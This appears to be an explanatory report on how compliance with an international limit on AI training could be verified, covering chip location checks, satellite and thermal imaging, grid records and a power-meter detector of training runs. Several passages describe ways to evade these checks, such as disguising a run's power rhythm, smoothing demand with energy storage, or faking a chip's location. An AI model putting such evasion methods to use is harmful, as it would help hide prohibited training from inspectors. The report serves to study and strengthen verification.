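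CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared timing checks with alternatives including video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Only timing checks and physical inspections met its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. They recommend running timing checks centrally and sending inspectors to follow up leads, but warn that timing checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

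Security is the main difficulty with location checks for an agreement between rival states. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. In *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the location feature could open chips to attack. Location checks also can't distinguish a smuggled chip that never replies from one that is broken or switched off.

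To interpret a reply, the verifier needs a register of where each chip should be. CSET recommends that a single body keep this information and update it whenever a chip changes hands. For an arms-control agreement, the register would also have to record disposals, since a chip that its owner has reported as scrapped may still work. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress reports that smugglers have deceived inspectors who relied on serial numbers, so physical checks are also necessary.

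### Products and laws in December 2026

Nvidia already sells chips that can take part in such a scheme. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the company's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 processors so far, a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and Voltgrid News reports that only its two newest chip families support the signed reports the software relies on.

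In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department may choose timing checks or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

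The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

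The bill was not yet law in early December, but its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Act is an export-control law, so it would cover American chips abroad but not those in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that tracked only the chips outside America. Both governments would also have to trust whoever ran the landmarks and the register.

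### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

A verifier could instead look for data centers, which are large and use a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying mainly on chips. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a violator may not need a large building. Many data centers are also not used for AI. Chips are more closely tied to the activity the agreement restricts, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

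The chips already sold are the biggest difficulty for this approach. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents left the factory before 2026, and no international register recorded where they went. If sales kept growing at the recent rate, these chips would soon be a small share of the total, but there could still be enough of them for a hidden run. The old stock shrinks only as chips wear out, which Epoch expects to take three to six years. Until then, the verifier would depend on owners to declare what they have and on inspectors to check.

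Chinese production is another gap, because American export records do not cover the AI chips that Huawei designs. Huawei's output is still modest. Epoch AI estimates that its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. But if an agreement stopped other stocks from growing, even a small undeclared output would matter more each year. Counting it would require inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and China would likewise want inspectors at the plants that supply Nvidia.

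An agreement would not cover chips in countries that have not signed it. Scher and Thiergart think export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. The United States and China together hold about 82% of the computing power sold since 2022. The other 18% would amount to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under a day if anyone could combine them.

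## What satellites and electricity records show about a site

Chip registers have gaps, so a verifier also needs to find and assess buildings. A large data center is hard to conceal because its cooling equipment, generators and power lines usually stand outdoors. Anyone can buy satellite images of this equipment without asking the operator, and in part of Britain the electricity network company publishes half-hourly electricity readings from data centers. These sources can show that a site is large and busy, but not whether it is training a model.

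### Estimating power from photographs

Epoch AI also studies individual sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, a combination of three features distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

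Generators and cooling equipment both help indicate a site's size. Air-quality permits often state the generators' capacity. Many operators install enough to meet peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Cooling equipment is a more general guide, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat the site must remove.

Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures their size. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is simple arithmetic:

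IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity supplied to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch normally estimates the whole site's peak demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

One of the sites is Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image of one building there shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The match supports the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but the computers may need much less cooling than that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 megawatts, a little over a third of what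 seven such towers could cool.

Epoch estimates that three buildings were running by September 2026, with a total IT power of 237 megawatts. It converts power to computing capacity by inferring which chips Google was installing when each building opened. The first and third buildings have the same estimated power, but Epoch estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Its estimate for the whole site is 199,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days at 40% efficiency.

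Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Omaha, that uncertainty alone widens the estimate of 15 days to a range of 10 to 20, not counting any error in the guess about the chips. Additional sources help. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

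Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon halls have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them, although a single hall can hold tens of thousands of chips. Images rarely show who is using a site. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative.

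The date when a building starts operating is often a guess too. Epoch assumed that Omaha's third building opened on 30 June 2026 because an image from May showed little construction left to do. Spinning fans are better evidence that a building is operating. Many imaging satellites record different colours at slightly different instants, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* uses these smears, along with cars parked at the entrances, to conclude that two buildings at a Meta site are operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same test to a building in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, where a foreign verifier would have little other evidence.

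### Checking companies' statements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with public statements about two sites. The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August.

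At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, satellite images helped estimate the power supply. The local utility had announced that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. A second substation looked about the same size from above, which suggested another 150, and the utility's later statements matched this estimate. The cooling equipment gave a much wider estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, for a site with a published capacity of 300. Photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, while xAI's permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

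A verifier could enforce a limit on visible equipment in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite imagery as one part of verification for future AI agreements, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team of imagery analysts. But it finds images better for following construction than operation, because a finished site changes little on the outside. Images don't show the chips or what the chips are doing. Clouds can hide the ground, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. The analyst who wrote the federation's study had also worked on Epoch's site database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's method.

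Both studies began with sites that somebody had already reported. Epoch finds most of its sites through news, company announcements and earlier research. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Finding undeclared sites is harder. The Federation doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data center above that size and missed the four smaller ones. The test doesn't show how many factories the classifier would wrongly flag as data centers in a search of a whole country.

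Below 10 megawatts, data centres and other buildings become harder to tell apart by sight. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 290 H100s that could reach the draft agreement's ceiling in 100 days would be very hard to spot from above.

### Heat seen from orbit

Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight, but a thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it can show whether equipment is running, by day or night. Landsat's thermal images have a resolution of about 100 metres, so a whole data hall may fill only a few pixels. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution as fine as 3.5 metres, enough to separate one group of cooling units from the next.

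In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, a site full of chips that earn digital currency by competing to solve numerical puzzles. SatVu claims that the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active and which are dormant, and that it reveals "near-real-time activity". *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that SatVu's only satellite had failed in December 2023, so the image was probably about two years old. SatVu did not name the mine, but the article suggests it was the Riot Platforms site, which uses 700 megawatts.

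Seven hundred megawatts of bitcoin mining releases as much heat as 700 megawatts of AI computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly, but a bitcoin mine would too. A verifier would need permits, company accounts or an inspection to learn what kind of chips were inside. Many mines could be mistaken for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

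SatVu has since launched two more satellites, in March and October 2026. SatVu's *High fidelity thermal intelligence from space* claims that with both, the company can image any place on Earth every one or two days, and places at northern latitudes up to 12 times a day. It plans to have nine satellites and make 10 to 20 visits a day. These are the company's own figures, and its first satellite worked for only about six months, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*.

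Regular thermal images could still help a verifier check that chips ordered to be switched off under the draft agreement stay off. If a large hall that should be idle began to give off heat, the verifier could send inspectors within days.

### Electricity records from 96 British sites

UK Power Networks distributes electricity in London and the south-east and east of England. It publishes half-hourly readings for data centers in its area, starting in January 2023. Each reading is the power a site drew from the grid divided by the maximum it has booked. The company withholds the sites' names and gives only the voltage of each connection and whether one company or several tenants use the building.

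Computer Weekly's *Data dive* charted the readings for 96 sites up to April 2026, in three groups by voltage. The 12 sites with the highest-voltage connections are probably the largest. Their line has jagged peaks from November 2025 into March, which the article calls the signature of initial model training. It also attributes spikes in late 2024 to the start of large training runs. Its main evidence for the later peaks is that they began in the same month that the cloud company Nebius opened a 16-megawatt cluster in Surrey with several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

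The timing fits the arrival of new chips, but it doesn't point to training in particular. A cloud company's customers may use its chips for training or inference. Engineers also run new hardware at high load to find faults before customers arrive. Computer Weekly lists this stage, known as burn-in, among the causes of rising load. The data has no site names, so nobody can use it to check whether the Surrey cluster caused the peaks.

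The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to computing. If a site draws 12 megawatts and has booked 100, its ratio is 12%. If it books another 50, the ratio falls to 8% although nothing inside has changed. Computer Weekly partly attributes a sharp fall in late 2023 to increased bookings. It attributes peaks at the smallest sites in July and August 2025 to air conditioning during heatwaves. For a giant spike in late March 2026, it suggests that operators were drawing power to avoid losing unused capacity under new rules, although the deadline it gives, 13 March, had already passed. A verifier would need records from the site itself to rule out all these causes before treating a peak as a sign of training.

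### A one-second rhythm in slow data

Even a perfect record of this kind would not show the iteration cadence. The table shows how many one-second iterations would occur between consecutive readings.

| Source | Time between readings | Iterations in that time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half-hourly electricity record | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| Thermal images, 12 a day | 2 hours | 7,200 |
| Thermal images, one a day | 24 hours | 86,400 |
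| Epoch's last two image-based updates on Omaha | 7 months | 18 million |

The electricity reading is also an average, so it doesn't show the swings. In the earlier example, each of the 2,000 H100s draws 700 watts while it computes and 400 while it waits. If they wait for a quarter of every second, each chip averages 625 watts, and together they use 625 kilowatt-hours in half an hour. The reading would be the same if the chips served customers at a steady 625 watts each.

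Thermal video is fast enough in principle to capture a rhythm of one beat per second, but the cooling system smooths out the rhythm before the heat leaves the building. SatVu says its satellites can film for up to 60 seconds at 25 frames a second. If the 2,000 chips share a cooling loop with 10 tonnes of water, a drop of 600 kilowatts for a quarter of a second changes the water's temperature by about 0.004°C. SatVu says only that its camera's sensitivity is better than 2°C, which is about 500 times that change.

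### Steady load and daily demand

Even records with infrequent readings can capture the daily rise and fall of inference load, which training lacks. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes a weekly pattern. A site whose load drops every night and weekend is probably serving people, but a verifier might want a closer look if the load stays level for six weeks.

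But many data centers have a nearly level load. Prismatic Labs' *The Cloud Kettle Index*, a small project that used readings from the same 96 British sites, found that average weekday load varied by at most 5.8% across the day. Few of these sites are likely to train large models. The average can hide a stronger pattern at a single site, but it gives a verifier no reason to treat a flat load as unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and telephone exchanges also draw steady power.

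Batch inference makes the daily pattern even less informative, because operators have a commercial reason to run it when customers leave chips free. Suppose customers use 90 megawatts at a site during the day and 40 at night. If batch inference uses another 50 at night, the site draws 90 megawatts around the clock without training anything.

AI jobs that can wait use a good deal of power. In *AI Data Centres in Power Grids*, Yu, Teng and colleagues analysed two months of AI jobs on 6,742 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba. Jobs that waited at least ten minutes to start made up 5.5% of the total but used more than 20% of the power. They propose rescheduling long jobs to reduce peak demand, which would also flatten the daily power curve. The records date from 2019 and 2020, before chatbots became popular, so the share may be different now.

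### Oscillations on the public grid

Synchrophasors are grid sensors that take readings much faster than billing meters. They measure voltage and current dozens of times a second and timestamp each reading precisely, so engineers can compare places hundreds of kilometres apart. They have detected at least one data center from a distance. Mughees and colleagues describe an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. It began one night with voltage flicker at three substations, shortly after four nearby hydroelectric units had reduced their output. Sensors over a wide area recorded it for nearly two hours, and the utility, Dominion Energy, traced it to a single campus.

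The oscillation was much faster than a one-second training cadence, and the computing probably didn't cause it. Its frequency matches that of the control circuits in backup power supplies or in rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current. Mughees and colleagues think these controls interacted with a weak part of the grid. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) calls the event "rare field evidence" that a data center can cause oscillations visible on the grid.

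The evidence for the slower rhythm of training comes from models of power grids. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated a data center whose demand swung about once a second, and the same rhythm appeared in the frequency of the simulated grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a mathematical method for finding where on a grid such swings would have the greatest effect. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations.

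A training run would usually have little effect on a large grid. In July 2026, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centers to switch nearly 3.9 gigawatts of demand to backup supplies, and the frequency of the eastern North American grid peaked at 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. If 100,000 H100s each swung by 300 watts at the same time, demand would change by 30 megawatts, which in simple proportion would move the frequency by less than a thousandth of a hertz. Resonance in the grid could amplify the effect, but batteries at the site could reduce it.

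Even if a verifier found a one-second swing on the grid, training might not be the cause. Mughees and colleagues list other sources of slow oscillation at data centers, including chillers and pumps that switch on and off together. Where several data centers share a connection, grid operators generally can't tell from the combined signal which one is causing the swing, so the verifier would need a fast meter on each site's own supply.

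## Detecting training with a power meter at the site boundary

A verifier can clamp a fast meter around a site's incoming power cable, seal it against tampering and read it without relying on anything the operator reports. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well such readings reveal large training runs, including ones the operator tries to hide. In their simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run.

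Three months earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten had concluded that a site with 10,000 H100s has no distinctive power signature from outside. They considered the size of its load, which many factories match, while Kimpson and colleagues looked at how the load changes from second to second.

### Why training leaves a line in the spectrum

A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. If a site's demand repeats the same pattern every second, its spectrum has narrow peaks, or lines, at 1 hertz (one cycle a second) and at multiples of 1 hertz. For a load that switches between two levels, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives the height of each line:

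amplitude of line h = (2 × swing / πh) × |sin(πhD)|

Here h is 1 for the line at the basic frequency, 2 for the line at twice that frequency, and so on. D is the share of each cycle that the load spends at the higher level. In the earlier example of 2,000 H100s, the site's average demand is 1,250 kilowatts, the swing is 600 kilowatts, and D is 0.75. The line at 1 hertz then has an amplitude of 270 kilowatts, and the lines at 2 and 3 hertz have amplitudes of about 190 and 90 kilowatts.

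Measurements from a real training job are consistent with this. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from racks of H100s during a large training run, with the variation concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz. The work came from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, which were trying to protect power grids from these swings.

Decode also proceeds in steps, but serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the steps keep changing in length and power. New prompts arrive irregularly, and each one briefly raises a chip's power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that prefill draws 80% to 90% of a chip's rated power and decode draws 40% to 60%. The resulting power changes spread over a wide range of frequencies, and no single frequency stands out. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at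 the root cause* (2026) also states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training runs on the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which has 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second and an average power drop of 30% during each exchange of results. That model does not cover inference, so they built their own from irregular pulses and deliberately loud random noise. In the range of frequencies they searched, simulated inference varies more in total than simulated training, but its peaks are about a tenth as prominent.

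The training line's frequency also changes during a run. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheated chip or congested cable slows the whole run. Such faults can reduce speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. If an iteration lengthens from 1 second to 1.25 seconds, the line moves from 1 hertz to 0.8.

### Following a moving line

The detector uses a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and astronomers later adopted to search for gravitational waves from spinning neutron stars. It takes 20 readings a second and analyzes them in five-minute blocks of 6,000.

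The method first cuts the readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before, and computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies one sixteenth of a hertz apart. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, which gives 23 frequency bins.

The detector then divides the power in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A bin at the median gets a value of 0, and a bin at 2.7 times the median gets 1. Each frame has its own median, so a general rise in the site's demand does not look like a line.

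In the last step, the detector finds the best path through the frames. A path consists of one bin from each frame. Its total is the sum of the bins' values, minus a penalty whenever it moves to a different bin. The final score is the best total divided by the number of frames:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

- V is the score, and N is the number of frames, here 36.
- kⱼ is the number of the bin that the path occupies in frame j.
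- L(kⱼ, j) is the logarithmic value of that bin. The first sum adds these values over all the frames.
- |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of bins the path moves between one frame and the next. The second sum adds up all the moves.
- λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1.
- "max" means the highest total among all possible paths.

There are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, and then extends those 23 paths to the next frame.

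The penalty separates training from noise. When a training line drifts by one bin, the path loses one point but then collects high values for as long as the line stays there. In inference noise, the brightest bin jumps around at random, so a path either loses many points on large jumps or collects only ordinary values. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated traces without a large training run exceed.

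Tests that look for a fixed frequency fail because of the drift. Kimpson and colleagues tried one that uses 51-second segments, which concentrate the signal from a steady cadence into a very narrow peak. It caught 98% of runs when the cadence was steady. When the cadence typically drifted by 0.1 hertz, the peak spread across several frequency bins and the test caught 59%. At 0.4 hertz, it caught 23%. A second test, which requires the cycles to stay in step for the full five minutes, caught at most 3% even without drift, because individual iterations vary in length. The path-following detector caught every run with drift up to 0.4 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz.

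In these simulations, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI load at its peak, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the permitted case, inference replaced the large run. The results therefore apply to a site that runs mostly one workload. Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the large run's share to as little as 20% and still detected it every time, but they filled the remaining load with other training jobs. In a separate test, detectors that combined several measurements found a run that made up half of a site's load. Neither test shows whether the method would find a run on a tenth of the chips alongside a large amount of inference.

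### What the meter needs

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged over a full second, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out.

Two readings a second is enough only for a simple meter without a filter. In theory, that rate captures frequencies up to 1 hertz, and faster cycles appear at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still find them. Many meters filter out these faster cycles to avoid misleading readings, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

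Suitable instruments are common. Synchrophasors already report 30 or 60 times a second (Cheerla, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, 2026). In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) asked grid companies to install recorders at large computing sites, including some that record continuously. Its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), also recommends that grid planners ask what each site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and review a site again if the owner converts it to a very different use. Compliance is voluntary, and the recordings would go to grid companies, so a verifier would need a separate right to see them.

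A single meter at the grid connection may miss part of a site's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site can generate its own power, and many new AI sites do. The verifier therefore has to meter every source, including on-site generators.

### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all. The detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing a large share of windows under seven of the eight disguises. One disguise hid 88% of windows from them without slowing the training.

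Of the three remaining settings, one hid 24% of windows from the path-following detector but made training take 2.6 times as long, and another hid 12% but made it take 4.8 times as long. The third hid 55% without slowing the chips. In a separate test, a variant of that disguise hid 73% and was the strongest found.

These last two disguises have a different drawback, because the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small, 30-million-weight language model with and without the disguises. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computing to reach the same quality. The strongest disguise needed 93% more, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for it. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a frontier model would need, and such a model can be thousands of times larger. A formula from earlier research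 predicted 163% where the experiment found 267%, so it is a poor basis for estimating the figure for larger models.

A real run lasts much longer than one five-minute window, so the verifier can use evidence from many windows. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with the strongest disguise, each for 24 hours, and combined the evidence from all 288 windows in each run. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 permitted windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into a multiplier, 1/(2√p). They raised an alarm once the product of the multipliers passed 1,000. A window in the middle of the permitted range has a multiplier of 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a multiplier of 35, so an alarm is raised if the first two windows both score that high.

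This test flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught every run with the other disguise within six hours. The test was designed to keep the chance of a false alarm at a site below 0.1%, however long the verifier watched. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

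Most of the 13% of runs that escaped detection would have escaped however long the monitoring lasted. In 25 of them, high-scoring windows were too rare to offset the ordinary ones, so the product did not tend to grow. A better detector might catch some of these runs. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one, the single-window detection rate against the strongest disguise rose from 28% to 36%.

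Nearly doubling the computing may not deter a government, since the disguise would add roughly $1 million to $2 million in chip rental for a run at the draft agreement's ceiling. The delay is a bigger obstacle because, on 290 H100s, the disguise would lengthen that run from about 100 days to 190, giving inspectors and intelligence services more time to find it.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

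Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the detector on a real site. Their model of training is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked their model of inference against real readings. If real inference is more rhythmic than simulated inference, the false alarm rate will be higher than 1%. A verifier would have to reset the threshold at each site, using readings from a time when it was sure nobody was training there.

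Public data on how large AI sites draw power is scarce. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behavior of data centers and other large computing loads. None reported a model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a new, measured disturbance. The review mainly concerns how sites react to faults on the grid, but secrecy about power use also affects research on detecting training.

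Field evidence suggests that a workload's rhythm can pass through a real site's power equipment. Cheerla describes a year of synchrophasor records from Dominion Energy that contained a rhythm of about 0.4 hertz. Engineers first mistook it for grid instability, then recognised it as a computing workload cycling. Cheerla mentions this while discussing AI training but does not identify the workload.

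The detector's search starts at 0.3 hertz, so it leaves out the main line of any training run whose iterations take longer than 3.3 seconds. Some training is that slow. Choukse and colleagues report power swings that repeat at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses iterations of 1 to 10 seconds (0.1 to 1 hertz). The lines at multiples of a slow run's main frequency may still fall inside the search range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

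The method also assumes that all the chips work in step. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one loosely synchronised run, and three detectors caught it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. They did not simulate reinforcement learning, where the training line may be present only about a fifth of the time. The score is an average over all frames, so such a line adds only about a fifth as much to it as a constant one. The detector is therefore best suited to pre-training.

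### Permitted work with a regular rhythm

A steady rhythm in the site's power draw can trigger an alarm, but training is only one possible cause of that rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model but have a power cycle similar to that of training. One was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts, another was a program unrelated to AI that repeated the same calculation, and a third performed every step of training and then discarded the new weights. All three detectors classified each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

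This result is weak evidence about how often false alarms would occur, because Kimpson and colleagues deliberately gave these loads a training-like rhythm. It does show that better analysis of the same readings can't solve the problem, because a detector that uses only a power meter can't distinguish two loads that draw power in the same way.

In practice, a site's power draw is likely to show several regular swings that aren't evidence of training. One source is the control loop that keeps each chip's power within limits. On a single Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a spectral line from this loop at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. The effect should matter less at a large site, because each chip's loop runs at its own rate and most of the swings cancel.

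Prefill is another possible cause. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes how large services now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. The decode group draws steady power. Under constant demand, the prefill group processes one batch of prompts after another, and its power draw may fall into a regular cycle. Batch inference, including bulk evaluation, could produce the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues raised both possibilities but measured neither. Common serving software may soften the effect because it splits long prompts into chunks by default. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) found that this makes power rise and fall more gradually.

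Gravitational-wave astronomers list the frequencies at which their own instruments produce narrowband noise, and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make a similar list for each site, but would need access to the site's hardware. Ignoring the listed frequencies could also cause the verifier to miss training that produced a signal at one of them.

Permitted training can also cause alarms. The eight small jobs in the simulations did not, because each made up little more than 1% of the load and the threshold allowed for them. A larger permitted job would stand out. Under the draft agreement, a company with 2,000 H100s could fine-tune a model for about three and a half hours, long enough to fill 40 five-minute windows, before the job reached 10^22 FLOP and needed approval.

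The line's duration gives some indication of the run's size. If all 2,000 chips trained for a full day, they would perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the approval level. But several small permitted runs in a row could produce a similar record. Kimpson and colleagues note that estimating a run's size would require measuring total energy, which gives only a loose limit on the amount of computing.

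### Why operators smooth their power

The power swings that reveal training can also damage power plants and destabilise the grid, so grid companies want data center operators to reduce them. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some proposed data centers have been refused because of the risk. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (April 2026) recommended that AI training sites smooth their demand as grid companies direct. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. CAISO, California's grid operator, is considering its own limits in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026).

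A site could meet such a limit and still be detectable. If 100,000 H100s behaved like those in the example, their line would have an amplitude of 13.5 megawatts, and the operator would have to cut it by about a quarter to meet Southern Company's limit. In the simulations, removing half of the signal at the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the range lowered the rate to about half.

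Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth power. In one, software gives the chips extra calculations while they wait. In another, the chip keeps its own power above a set minimum. Both methods waste energy. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, the second method used about 10.5% more energy and still left some variation in power. Kimpson and colleagues tested a disguise that similarly raises power during the waits, and it hid no runs from their detector.

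Energy storage, the third method, is a greater problem for the verifier. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute, so the supply cable carries a nearly constant load. This takes very little storage. An H100 in the example draws 75 watts more than its average for three quarters of a second, so storing about 56 joules would level out its demand.

Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies that store 65 joules per chip. Nvidia's newer chips draw more power than an H100, so they need more storage for the same cycle. Still, when Nvidia tested the power supplies on a rack training a language model, they "largely eliminated" variations in the power it drew from the grid and cut its peak demand by 30%. Slower cycles need proportionally more storage. The EasyRider prototype can spread a sudden change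 in a rack's power over 30 seconds or more, which would be long enough to smooth out nearly all the cycles that Choukse and colleagues report.

Operators have not settled on one method for smoothing power spikes. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the company uses software on its existing machines, partly because it expects the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks to last only one or two years. Choukse and colleagues were more optimistic about how long chip-level smoothing would last, but they wanted more experience with it on real training jobs.

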